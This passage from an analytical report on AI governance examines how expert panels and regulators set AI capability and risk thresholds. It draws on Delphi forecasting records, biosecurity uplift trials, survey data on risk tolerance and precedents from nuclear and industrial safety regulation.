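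The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to be too lax than too strict, which is a value judgement. The median of what the regulator believes about the danger point is best only if both mistakes are equally bad. If a lax threshold is three times as bad as a strict one, the regulator should choose the 25th percentile. If it is nine times as bad, the regulator should choose the 10th, and if it is 99 times as bad, the 1st.

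If the ten experts' answers are estimates of the danger point and the regulator considers each equally likely to be right, any threshold from 30 to 40 gives the lowest expected loss, 27 units. A regulator who wants to be safe would choose 30, the strictest answer. A threshold at the median, 55, has an expected loss of 67 units, about two and a half times as much.

If every expert then moves halfway to the median without learning anything new, the strictest answer rises from 30 to 42.5 while the median does not change. A regulator who follows the same cautious rule now sets a threshold 12.5 points laxer. If the first answers still reflect the true uncertainty, there is a 30% chance that the danger point lies below the new threshold, since three of the ten experts originally put it at 40 or lower. If everyone moves halfway again, the strictest answer rises to 48.75.

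Requiring consensus therefore makes it harder to set a cautious threshold, because each extra round can raise the low end of the range. A regulator who wants to use a low percentile needs the experts to show how unsure they are, even if they don't agree.

### When the spread is a fair measure of uncertainty

All this assumes that the spread of the experts' answers reflects their uncertainty about the danger point. If the experts converge because they have seen good new test results, their uncertainty has fallen and the laxer threshold is justified. The facilitator can find out whether that is why they converged only by asking what changed their minds. The assumption fails if the answers differ because the experts disagree about how much risk to accept, which is not uncertainty about where the danger point lies.

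The spread can also be too narrow from the start, because an expert who answers 50 isn't certain that the danger point is 50. Suppose each expert thinks the danger point is equally likely to be at their answer, 15 points below it or 15 points above it. The best threshold for the original panel then falls from between 30 and 40 to between 25 and 30. After the experts move halfway to the median, it lies between 32.5 and 37.5. If the panel always chooses the strictest of the best thresholds, convergence now loosens its choice by 7.5 points instead of 12.5. Asking experts for ranges as well as best guesses therefore gives some protection, provided they don't narrow their ranges merely because their colleagues agree with them.

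Another mistake is counting caution twice. An expert asked when a developer "should hold the model back" may believe the danger point is 50 and answer 40 to leave a margin. If the regulator then takes the 10th percentile of such answers, the threshold includes both the experts' margin and the regulator's. The facilitator can avoid this by asking for the danger point itself and leaving the margin to the regulator.

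Using the strictest of ten answers as the threshold also makes it depend on one person. If the expert who answered 30 drops out, the threshold becomes 40, and a panelist who wanted to stop all development could lower it to 0 by answering 0. Fitting a smooth curve to all ten answers makes the result less dependent on any one of them. If the curve is a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is about 33 for the first answers and 44 after the experts move halfway to the median, so convergence still loosens the threshold by 11 points.

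A regulator could fix the cost ratio before the first round and then have the facilitator calculate the cautious percentile from both the first and the last answers. If the last answers give a less strict threshold, the facilitator should be able to name the evidence that made the experts more certain. If there is none, the regulator has good reason to use the spread of the first answers.

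## Errors the whole panel shares

The spread of the first answers measures how much the experts disagree, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. Suppose the ten invented experts have all read the same test report, which makes AI models look less useful to attackers than they are. Each expert then names a score 15 points higher than he or she would have after reading an accurate report. The median is 15 points too lax, but the spread is unchanged.

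### Why more experts and more rounds don't help

Statisticians split the expected error of a panel's mean like this:

expected squared error = bias² + variance × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The bias is the error that would remain after averaging many panels of the same kind. The variance measures how far a single expert's error typically lies from that average, n is the number of experts, and r is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when all the experts make the same error.

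If AI experts all read reports that always err in the same direction, those reports create bias. If the direction varies between reports, the errors cancel over many questions, but the experts still err together on any single question, which raises r. A regulator who needs one threshold is asking a single question, so they can't tell these two effects apart.

The table shows the typical random error, in points, that remains in the panel's mean if each expert's answer has a standard deviation of 20 points. It leaves out bias.

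| Correlation between experts' errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | Unlimited experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 14.2 | 14.1 |

If experts' errors are independent, going from 10 to 100 experts removes two-thirds of the random error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same increase removes only 0.6 points, and the 100 experts have about as much random error as two experts with independent errors. A facilitator with ten experts would reduce the error far more by lowering the correlation to 0.2, for example by recruiting people who rely on different evidence, than by inviting 90 more who have read the same reports. Adding experts doesn't reduce bias. With a bias of 15 points and a correlation of 0.5, the typical total error is 21.1 points with 10 experts and 20.7 with 100.

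The published margin of error would understate the panel's real error. When the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers differ less from each other than from the truth, and the standard deviation of those answers is about 14 points. The usual formula divides this by the square root of 100, the number of experts, and gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is a tenth of the real random error.

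Extra rounds can make shared errors harder to see. Suppose ten experts' errors each have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.5. If all ten experts move halfway to the group's mean, the mean stays the same and its typical error is still 14.8 points. Each expert's own standard deviation falls to about 16, while the correlation between their errors rises to 0.81. A new round helps only if someone brings information that the others lacked.

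Japan's national technology surveys show how a second round changes experts' forecasts. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba compared the answers before and after feedback. The range of forecast dates narrowed for about half of the topics. For about a fifth, the expected date moved two or three years later. If the original forecasts were a decade too early, that shift would correct only a small part of the error.

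### The record of technology Delphis

Researchers can measure a shared error only once they know the right answer, and technology forecasts are the main case where they can eventually check a Delphi panel's answers against the facts. RAND ran the first large Delphi forecasting study, which Gordon and Helmer described in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964). They sent four questionnaires, about two months apart, to six panels on subjects from automation to the prevention of war. Of the roughly 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those worked for RAND or advised it. These ties to the same institution probably made the respondents' errors less independent.

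A panel's median answer could shift by decades between rounds. One question asked when people would widely accept drugs that change specific features of personality. The median answer was 2050 at first, then 2000, then 1983, though only a quarter of the first answers had been earlier than 1984. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question and some of the panelists were different, so they couldn't tell what caused the shift.

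News could also shift the panelists' estimates in the same direction. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel on war estimated the chance of another major war. None of those who answered both times raised their estimate for the next ten years, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original figure. Gordon and Helmer thought the events of those seven months had made most of them more optimistic. The panel's median was a 10% chance of war within ten years and 25% within 25 years. No such war came, but that hardly tests the forecast, since the panel had implied a 75% chance of no major war over the 25 years. Probabilities of an AI catastrophe will be just as hard to check.

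In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) looks back at the study and lists 13 forecasts that were on target, including organ transplants and central data banks, and five big misses: fusion power, general immunisation against infectious disease, limited weather control, a manned landing on Mars, and a world population below six billion in 2000. These counts don't give a hit rate, because Gordon took the examples from a much longer list and was judging his own study. He also counted whether something happened, regardless of whether it happened on time. Four of the misses are technologies that the panels expected too soon. The population panel instead expected too little growth, with estimates entirely below a simple extrapolation of past growth. An earlier review by Ament came out in 1970, before most of the forecast dates had arrived.

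In a later and harsher follow-up, *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi to assess their own predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

Japan has the longest record. Its government has surveyed experts about the next 30 years of technology roughly every five years since 1971, and between 1,316 and 2,482 people answered each of the first five surveys. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics in those surveys had come true, fully or in part. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所) published the share that had come true about 20 years after each survey in *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011).

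| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey therefore has a hit rate of 68% if partial successes count and 10% if they don't. The graders, themselves panels of experts, counted a topic as partly realised if some of its content had come true or if it had come true "from some viewpoints". Because the year a technology arrives is often hard to determine, they didn't compare forecast dates with actual ones, so a technology that came 15 years late could still count as a success.

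The same institute's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covers 1,596 topics, mostly from the two surveys after 1992. Its researchers first looked for evidence such as press releases, then sent unclear cases to experts, and finally had people experienced in such surveys confirm the grades. The result was again about 70%, and "partly realised" again included unclearly defined topics that had come true to some degree.

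These figures give little direct evidence of whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic, but they suggest optimism. Yokoo writes that the forecasts normally looked 15 to 20 years ahead, and 20 years later most topics were still incomplete. Some of the decline from 28% to 10% may reflect harder questions, since the later surveys included more basic science. The clearest case is a treatment to stop cancer from spreading. The experts moved its predicted date back in every survey, so thousands of answers over several decades didn't remove the error.

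Cloning, by contrast, came earlier than the experts expected. In the sixth survey, they predicted that scientists would clone livestock from body cells in 2015, but researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a far-sighted minority. A panel on AI dangers should worry more about capabilities that arrive early than about those that arrive late, because there may be no safeguards in place for a capability that arrives 18 years early.

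Few other countries have checked their forecasts so persistently, though *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the expert estimates in Britain's. Tichy's finding that self-rated specialists were the most optimistic panelists fits the Japanese and American records. AI experts have mostly underestimated AI's test results, although this pattern would suggest that they'd be too optimistic and predict dangerous abilities before they arrive.

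### Forecasts that AI models overtook

The 2022 tournament in which so many experts dropped out brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Four questions covered AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the year it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, experts had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given that outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%.

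The same advances in language models probably lay behind all four surprises, so together they are weaker evidence against the forecasters than four independent errors would be. Errors can be correlated across questions as well as across people. Someone who underestimated the pace of progress in 2022 would have been wrong about every test that depended on it.

Both groups made the opposite error about climate technology and overestimated progress. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, so they made smaller errors about AI but larger ones about carbon capture. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general faith in technology, although different experts answered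 the two sets of questions.

The group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual forecaster, as one would expect if some of the individual errors were independent. But it was no more accurate than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. A facilitator can easily make the same comparison by putting a trend line beside the panel's forecast and asking the experts to explain any gap.

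A study of biological risk went out of date even faster. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

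Most participants expected no model to reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute and its partner SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Models had probably also met another of the study's conditions by giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats. A minister who read only the 0.3% figure would have relied on an outdated view of AI, because the experts themselves would have put the risk five times higher given what models could already do.

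The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts and superforecasters every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three surveys the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, so haste is a poor explanation for their errors. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

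One question in that survey was about the time horizon, which measures how long a software task an AI model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs for it. At the start of the survey, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the best model's horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the gain expected for the year. METR warned in the same update that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so they could not have been used to enforce a threshold much higher than that.

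Experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Here that means AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most of the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can score these dates yet. But when 264 of the panelists repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's impact on society by 2040, both groups gave higher answers, and the superforecasters' increase was about twice the experts'. One upward revision may be a response to news. If panelists keep revising in the same direction, they are reacting too slowly, and a regulator should expect the next revision to go the same way.

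### The trial with 153 novices

Forecasters have underestimated how well AI models do on tests but overestimated how much the models help people in a laboratory. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

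Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three of the trial's core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Before anyone knew these results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each study group would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

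| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Even the lowest of the three groups' medians for people with AI was three times too high, so no weighting of them could have produced the right answer. The trial's own team had also overestimated success rates. After consulting experts and running pilots, it had planned for 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

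The low success rates also left the trial with little power to show whether AI helped. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate between about 2% and 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 27 ÷ 12 = 2.25, which is inside the trial's 95% interval for that ratio, 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.33, so they may have been close about how much AI adds, even though they were the furthest off about how hard the work is for beginners.

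The trial measured what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since users will become more skilled and newer models make fewer errors with genetic sequences. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. On computer-based tasks, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI already outperformed novices with only the internet and, on some tasks, experts.

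Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier biorisk study. Yet o3 had by then matched the virologists, which the earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The two studies had different participants and slightly different definitions, and some forecasters may not have heard about o3. But people may also revise their estimates less than they say they will, which would be a problem for a regulator who relies on a panel's conditional forecasts.

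When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range of answers narrowed considerably. This time they had seen real evidence as well as each other's forecasts. For a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, the middle half of their forecasts for the AI group's success rate fell between 6% and 7.5%. That range is very narrow, since chance alone could easily move the result of such a trial by three points.

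### Experts against trained forecasters

These studies don't give a facilitator a simple reason to prefer either group. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate overall. Experts did better on AI, and superforecasters did better on carbon capture and the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues caution that their groups were small and the differences weren't statistically significant, so the virologists' poor results may be partly bad luck.

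Superforecasters earn the name mainly by predicting geopolitical events. They are practised at estimating how often things of a given kind happen, which helps when most novices fail or a new technology stays expensive, but can mislead them when a trend speeds up. They seem to have learned from this. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did, but in 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

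Experts' accuracy on questions with early answers gives a regulator little help in deciding whom to believe on catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of long-term risk. In the biology survey, the 15 people who had predicted the trial best gave a large outbreak a median chance of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small given that the middle half of all the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

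Different panels can disagree more than the members of one panel do. An annual risk of 0.3% adds up to about 1.5% over five years, while the 272-expert panel's average probability of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 was 21.0%. Much of this gap arises because the larger panel included cyberattacks, counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe and reported means instead of medians. The choice of panelists, who may be unusually worried or unusually sceptical, could explain some of the rest.

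### How a slow panel falls behind

AI development continues while a Delphi panel is running. RAND's four questionnaires ran from June 1963 to January 1964. The 272 experts answered over three months, and SaferAI's cybersecurity estimates took weeks or months. In a post on the lessons of the laboratory trial, METR (2026) counts four new frontier models released during the trial. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

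If a score of 55 is the right capability threshold, it applies whether a model reaches it next month or in five years. But the evidence behind the threshold can become outdated. A model with the same score may become more dangerous once people have built better tools around it or learned how to ask it for help. The test may also stop distinguishing strong models from stronger ones, as METR's tasks did.

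The pace of progress matters too, because safeguards take time to build. METR notes that the filters companies recently introduced against chemical and biological misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A threshold that tells a developer when to start work has to come before the danger point:

starting threshold = danger point − points gained per month × months needed

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 55 on the invented test, the best score rises by three points a month, and safeguards take six months to prepare. The developer should start preparing them when the best score reaches 55 − 3 × 6 = 37. A panel that knows the danger point but expects only one point of progress a month will set the threshold at 49, which is 12 points too high. The score would then reach 55 two months after preparation began, four months before the safeguards were ready.

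Overestimating the danger makes the threshold too strict. Suppose a panel knows the pace of progress but, like the forecasters of the laboratory trial, thinks models help novices more than they do. It may put the danger point at 40. Its starting threshold is then 40 − 18 = 22, which is 15 points too low, and the developer delays useful work or builds safeguards long before anyone needs them.

A panel that makes both mistakes chooses 40 − 6 = 34, which is only three points too strict because the two errors happen to nearly cancel out. Correcting just one of them can make the threshold worse. If these experts learn from a new laboratory trial that the danger point is 55, but still expect slow progress, they will raise their threshold from 34 to 49, which is 12 points too lax.

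A facilitator can guard against this by asking separately how fast scores will rise and how dangerous a model with a given score would be, since the two questions depend on different evidence. Test results arrive with every new model, so the panel can check its forecast of scores within months and repeat it just before the regulator adopts the threshold. Evidence on real-world danger comes more slowly. METR's post proposes running trials like the one with 153 novices about twice a year, at roughly $1.9 million for the first, and recording predictions beforehand. Some models would then be in use for months before anyone had tested them this way, which the post describes as tolerable only if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

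## Risk tolerance as a value judgement

Better evidence can correct a panel's estimates of how dangerous AI models are and how fast they improve, but it can't settle how much danger people should accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked forecasters for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert answered 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. One government could treat those figures as a reason to halt development, while another could accept the risk for the sake of AI's benefits. The 272 experts likewise gave only probabilities, and Saeri and colleagues added the 10% reference level.

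### Same risk, different thresholds

Suppose two experts agree that a model scoring 55 on the invented test creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that this risk doubles with every ten points. Expert A would accept that risk. Expert B would accept only 1 in 10,000. Each expert's threshold is:

threshold = 55 + 10 × log₂(accepted yearly risk ÷ 0.001)

A's threshold is 55 and B's is about 22. They are 33 points apart without disagreeing on a single fact.

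Suppose the facilitator shows A and B a convincing study that halves the estimated risk at every score. Both raise their thresholds by ten points, to 65 and 32, and the gap is still 33. If the study had doubled the risk, they would have moved to 45 and 12. Feedback on the facts moves both thresholds by the same amount, so it will not bring A and B to the same number.

One reason for such a gap is that people disagree about how to weigh large disasters. A may count every death equally, while B thinks that one attack killing 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate fatal accidents. Dutch nuclear rules, which Koessler and colleagues cite, reflect B's view. They limit the yearly probability of an accident that kills ten people to 1 in 100,000, and this limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so for 1,000 deaths it is 1 in a billion. A limit that fell only in proportion to the deaths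 would be 1 in 10 million, 100 times laxer, and accident statistics can't show which rule is right.

Some disagreements about risk tolerance are disagreements about facts. If a panelist accepts more risk because she expects the model to speed up cancer research, evidence about that research could change her mind. A facilitator can identify these cases by asking panelists separately about the risk, the benefits, and how much risk the benefits would justify.

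### Compromise, deference and learning

If A and B see each other's original thresholds and settle halfway, they arrive at a score of about 38, which carries a yearly risk of roughly 1 in 3,000. B still considers that risk too high, and A considers the threshold needlessly strict. Legislators often make compromises like this, but voters chose them and can remove them. Nobody authorised A and B to bargain on other people's behalf, and on an anonymous panel the public can't see who gave up what.

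B might also move toward a laxer threshold because most of the panel wants one and B assumes the others know better. Deferring to them can be sensible on a factual question, but knowing more than B about computer security doesn't give someone a better claim to say how many deaths are acceptable.

People can still learn something that changes their tolerance, as patients and clinicians do when they consider each other's position. An engineer who learns that the most likely victims are hospital patients in countries that will gain little from the model may have good reason to want a stricter limit. But the final numbers look the same whether panelists learned, deferred or compromised. Even if they learned, a 75% consensus on tolerance is in effect a vote, and its authority depends on who was chosen for the panel.

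### The case for stating a limit

Koessler and colleagues point out that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states that level. Their hypothetical example of such a level is a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon. If the company writes the level down, outsiders can dispute it.

By late 2025, AI companies had mostly not specified how much risk they would accept or explained how they chose that level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies, some of which have since revised them. None stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had chosen its tolerance. OpenAI, for example, counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if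 the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but left unclear what probability of that harm it would accept.

A stated risk threshold has other advantages, according to Koessler and colleagues. It concerns harm to society directly, whereas a capability threshold may restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. It also lets companies compare dangers in the same unit. If a company's capability thresholds leave an expected toll of one death a year from cyberattacks and 100 from biological weapons, the company can see the imbalance and move some of its safety effort to biology. Because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can also look for cheaper or better ones without waiting for a new rule.

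Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of reducing a risk should count, and how cautious to be when these estimates are uncertain. Someone also has to decide how much future generations matter. People may never agree on these questions, but Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already answer them implicitly with every release. That is a good reason to debate the questions in public, though it doesn't make a sound answer more likely.

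Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions. Crossing one might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but wouldn't trigger an automatic ban. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk, if it has good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the capability brings substantial benefits. A company that finds the limit inconvenient could easily claim one of these exceptions, so someone outside the company should judge whether it applies.

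### What 166 experts agreed on

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set these thresholds and how. Schuett also co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They answered once and saw no feedback, so this was not a Delphi panel.

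| Who should set thresholds | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders, including governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts also wanted input from many groups, but not equally. Academic and research institutions scored 1.43, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04, and the public 0.66. About a quarter of the respondents were academics, and the public had no vote in this ranking. Some participants worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

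The experts agreed strongly that thresholds should be justified (1.42) and that conflicts of interest can influence them (1.54), but they reached no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold. For risk thresholds, they gave almost identical, lukewarm support to expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about inferring a limit from the risks people take in everyday life (−0.02). A regulator who tried all three supported methods could get three very different numbers and would have no basis in the survey for preferring one. "Expert opinion" is also ambiguous, because it could mean opinion about how large the risk is or about how much risk is acceptable.

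The experts preferred to start from threat models (also called risk models) when setting capability thresholds, an approach that scored 1.05. Basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, scored only 0.54. Private-sector participants were neutral about it (−0.08), while the others favoured it (0.70). This may be because companies know best how unreliable the risk estimates are, or because they don't want a standard that outsiders could use to challenge their thresholds.

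A public consultation was also open to anyone, but only 45 people responded. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed consulting the public. Because the respondents were few and self-selected, their answers can suggest arguments but can't show what the public wants.

### How other industries chose their limits

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have set limits in three ways: by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, by copying other industries, and by comparing costs with benefits. Most seem to have copied other industries, which may be why so many cap an individual's risk of death at the same level, one in a million a year.

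Limits for large accidents vary far more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances treat a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are 100,000 times stricter, with corresponding limits of 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. An AI regulator told to follow other industries could therefore justify a very wide range of limits.

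Shipping regulators weighed deaths against benefits by taking aviation's ratio of deaths to company revenue, their measure of benefits, and applying it to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances.

The history of Britain's nuclear limits shows most clearly who decided and on what authority. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. The regulator then published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). Comments were due by 6 May, three months after publication (Hansard, 1988). The government's Health and Safety Commission published the comments that November, a second public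 inquiry examined the document, and the regulator revised it in 1992. The concept of tolerable risk is still central to how Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation makes decisions.

This scheme distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it, and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. The scheme therefore has two limits. The regulator refuses any activity whose risk is above the upper limit. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

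The working group that drafted the document included specialists in radiation, reliability and psychology, as well as a company chairman. But their authority came from Parliament, which had created the Commission. The Commission's nine members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and a minister appointed its chairman. The Commission could not tell the Executive how to decide an individual licence, so these representatives had no say over whether a particular reactor met the standard.

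The Health and Safety Executive wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk "are not matters for experts alone" but for the people who bear the risk, and that these people are entitled to the best technical advice. Its example was a dam, which endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits. A calculation of total costs and benefits doesn't show how they are divided between these groups. The Executive concluded that only public discussion, representative institutions and legal processes could settle such questions.

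### How much AI risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half wouldn't accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

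These answers don't give a single limit. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44% of them expected aviation-level safety but didn't reject a 1% risk of catastrophe when the benefits were large enough (94% + 50% − 100%). A 1% risk is enormous by aviation's standards. People can say they want AI to be safe without giving anything up, so questions that include a trade-off, such as a delay, are a better measure of their tolerance. Noetel, who is arguing for stronger regulation, emphasizes the aviation figure most.

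People's answers also depend on the options they are given. In polling for the Minderoo Foundation's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, 36% of Australians preferred strict AI rules when they could also choose balanced or minimal ones, but 69% chose strict rules when they had only two options.

Americans seem more divided. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Some may accept the risk, and others may think that politicians can't do anything about it. The poll can't distinguish between them, so a regulator shouldn't read low political priority as consent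 to the risk.

### Who should choose the limit

The unstable survey answers support the case for letting experts choose. Experts know what a limit would cost, can keep limits consistent across different dangers, and can respond to a new model within weeks. The Health and Safety Executive recalled that many experts once opposed even discussing industrial risk in public, because they thought the numbers were too difficult and the debate would only provoke objections.

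The argument for consulting the public is that people who never agreed to a risk have a claim to decide whether others may impose it on them. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators have better reasons than companies to choose a limit that suits society, because a company earns the revenue from its model while strangers bear much of the harm. Experts employed by developers share some of the companies' incentives, and even independent experts have no mandate from the public. Poor survey answers are a reason to inform people and give them time to deliberate, as the British inquiries did, but not necessarily to leave them out.

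The two sides are easier to reconcile if experts and representatives do different jobs. Suppose a Delphi panel estimates only the yearly risk at each test score, and finds that it is 1 in 1,000 at a score of 55 and doubles every ten points. A legislature, advised on the costs and benefits, decides to tolerate a risk of 1 in 4,000, which sets the capability threshold at 35. If later evidence halves the risk at every score, the panel updates its estimates and the threshold rises to 45 without another vote.

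This arrangement also answers much of the objection about speed. Britain took about two years to go from Layfield's recommendation to a published document and four more to revise it, which would be far too slow for a capability threshold. But a society's tolerance for mass death doesn't change with every new model, so the legislature can set the risk limit once and review it occasionally, while the experts revise their estimates as often as needed. The legislature should choose the limit before it learns which companies' models would exceed it.

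A legislature could also copy the British pair of limits. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported a limit for unacceptable risk (1.25), another for broadly acceptable risk (0.91), and a duty to keep reducing risks between the two limits unless the cost is grossly disproportionate (0.90). Technical experts could then judge what further safeguards would cost and achieve, but they couldn't approve a model above the upper limit.

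Values can still enter through the definition of the risk. American regulators once limited three dangers of a rocket launch separately, at 30 in a million each, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. If a legislature allowed each of 24 AI risks a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the combined probability could reach about 1 in 400 a year. The legislature also has to say whether the limit covers all harm or only what a given model adds. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company judge its safeguards relative to its competitors' practices. If every company reasons that its rivals would cause the harm anyway, each can stay within its own limit while the total risk keeps growing.

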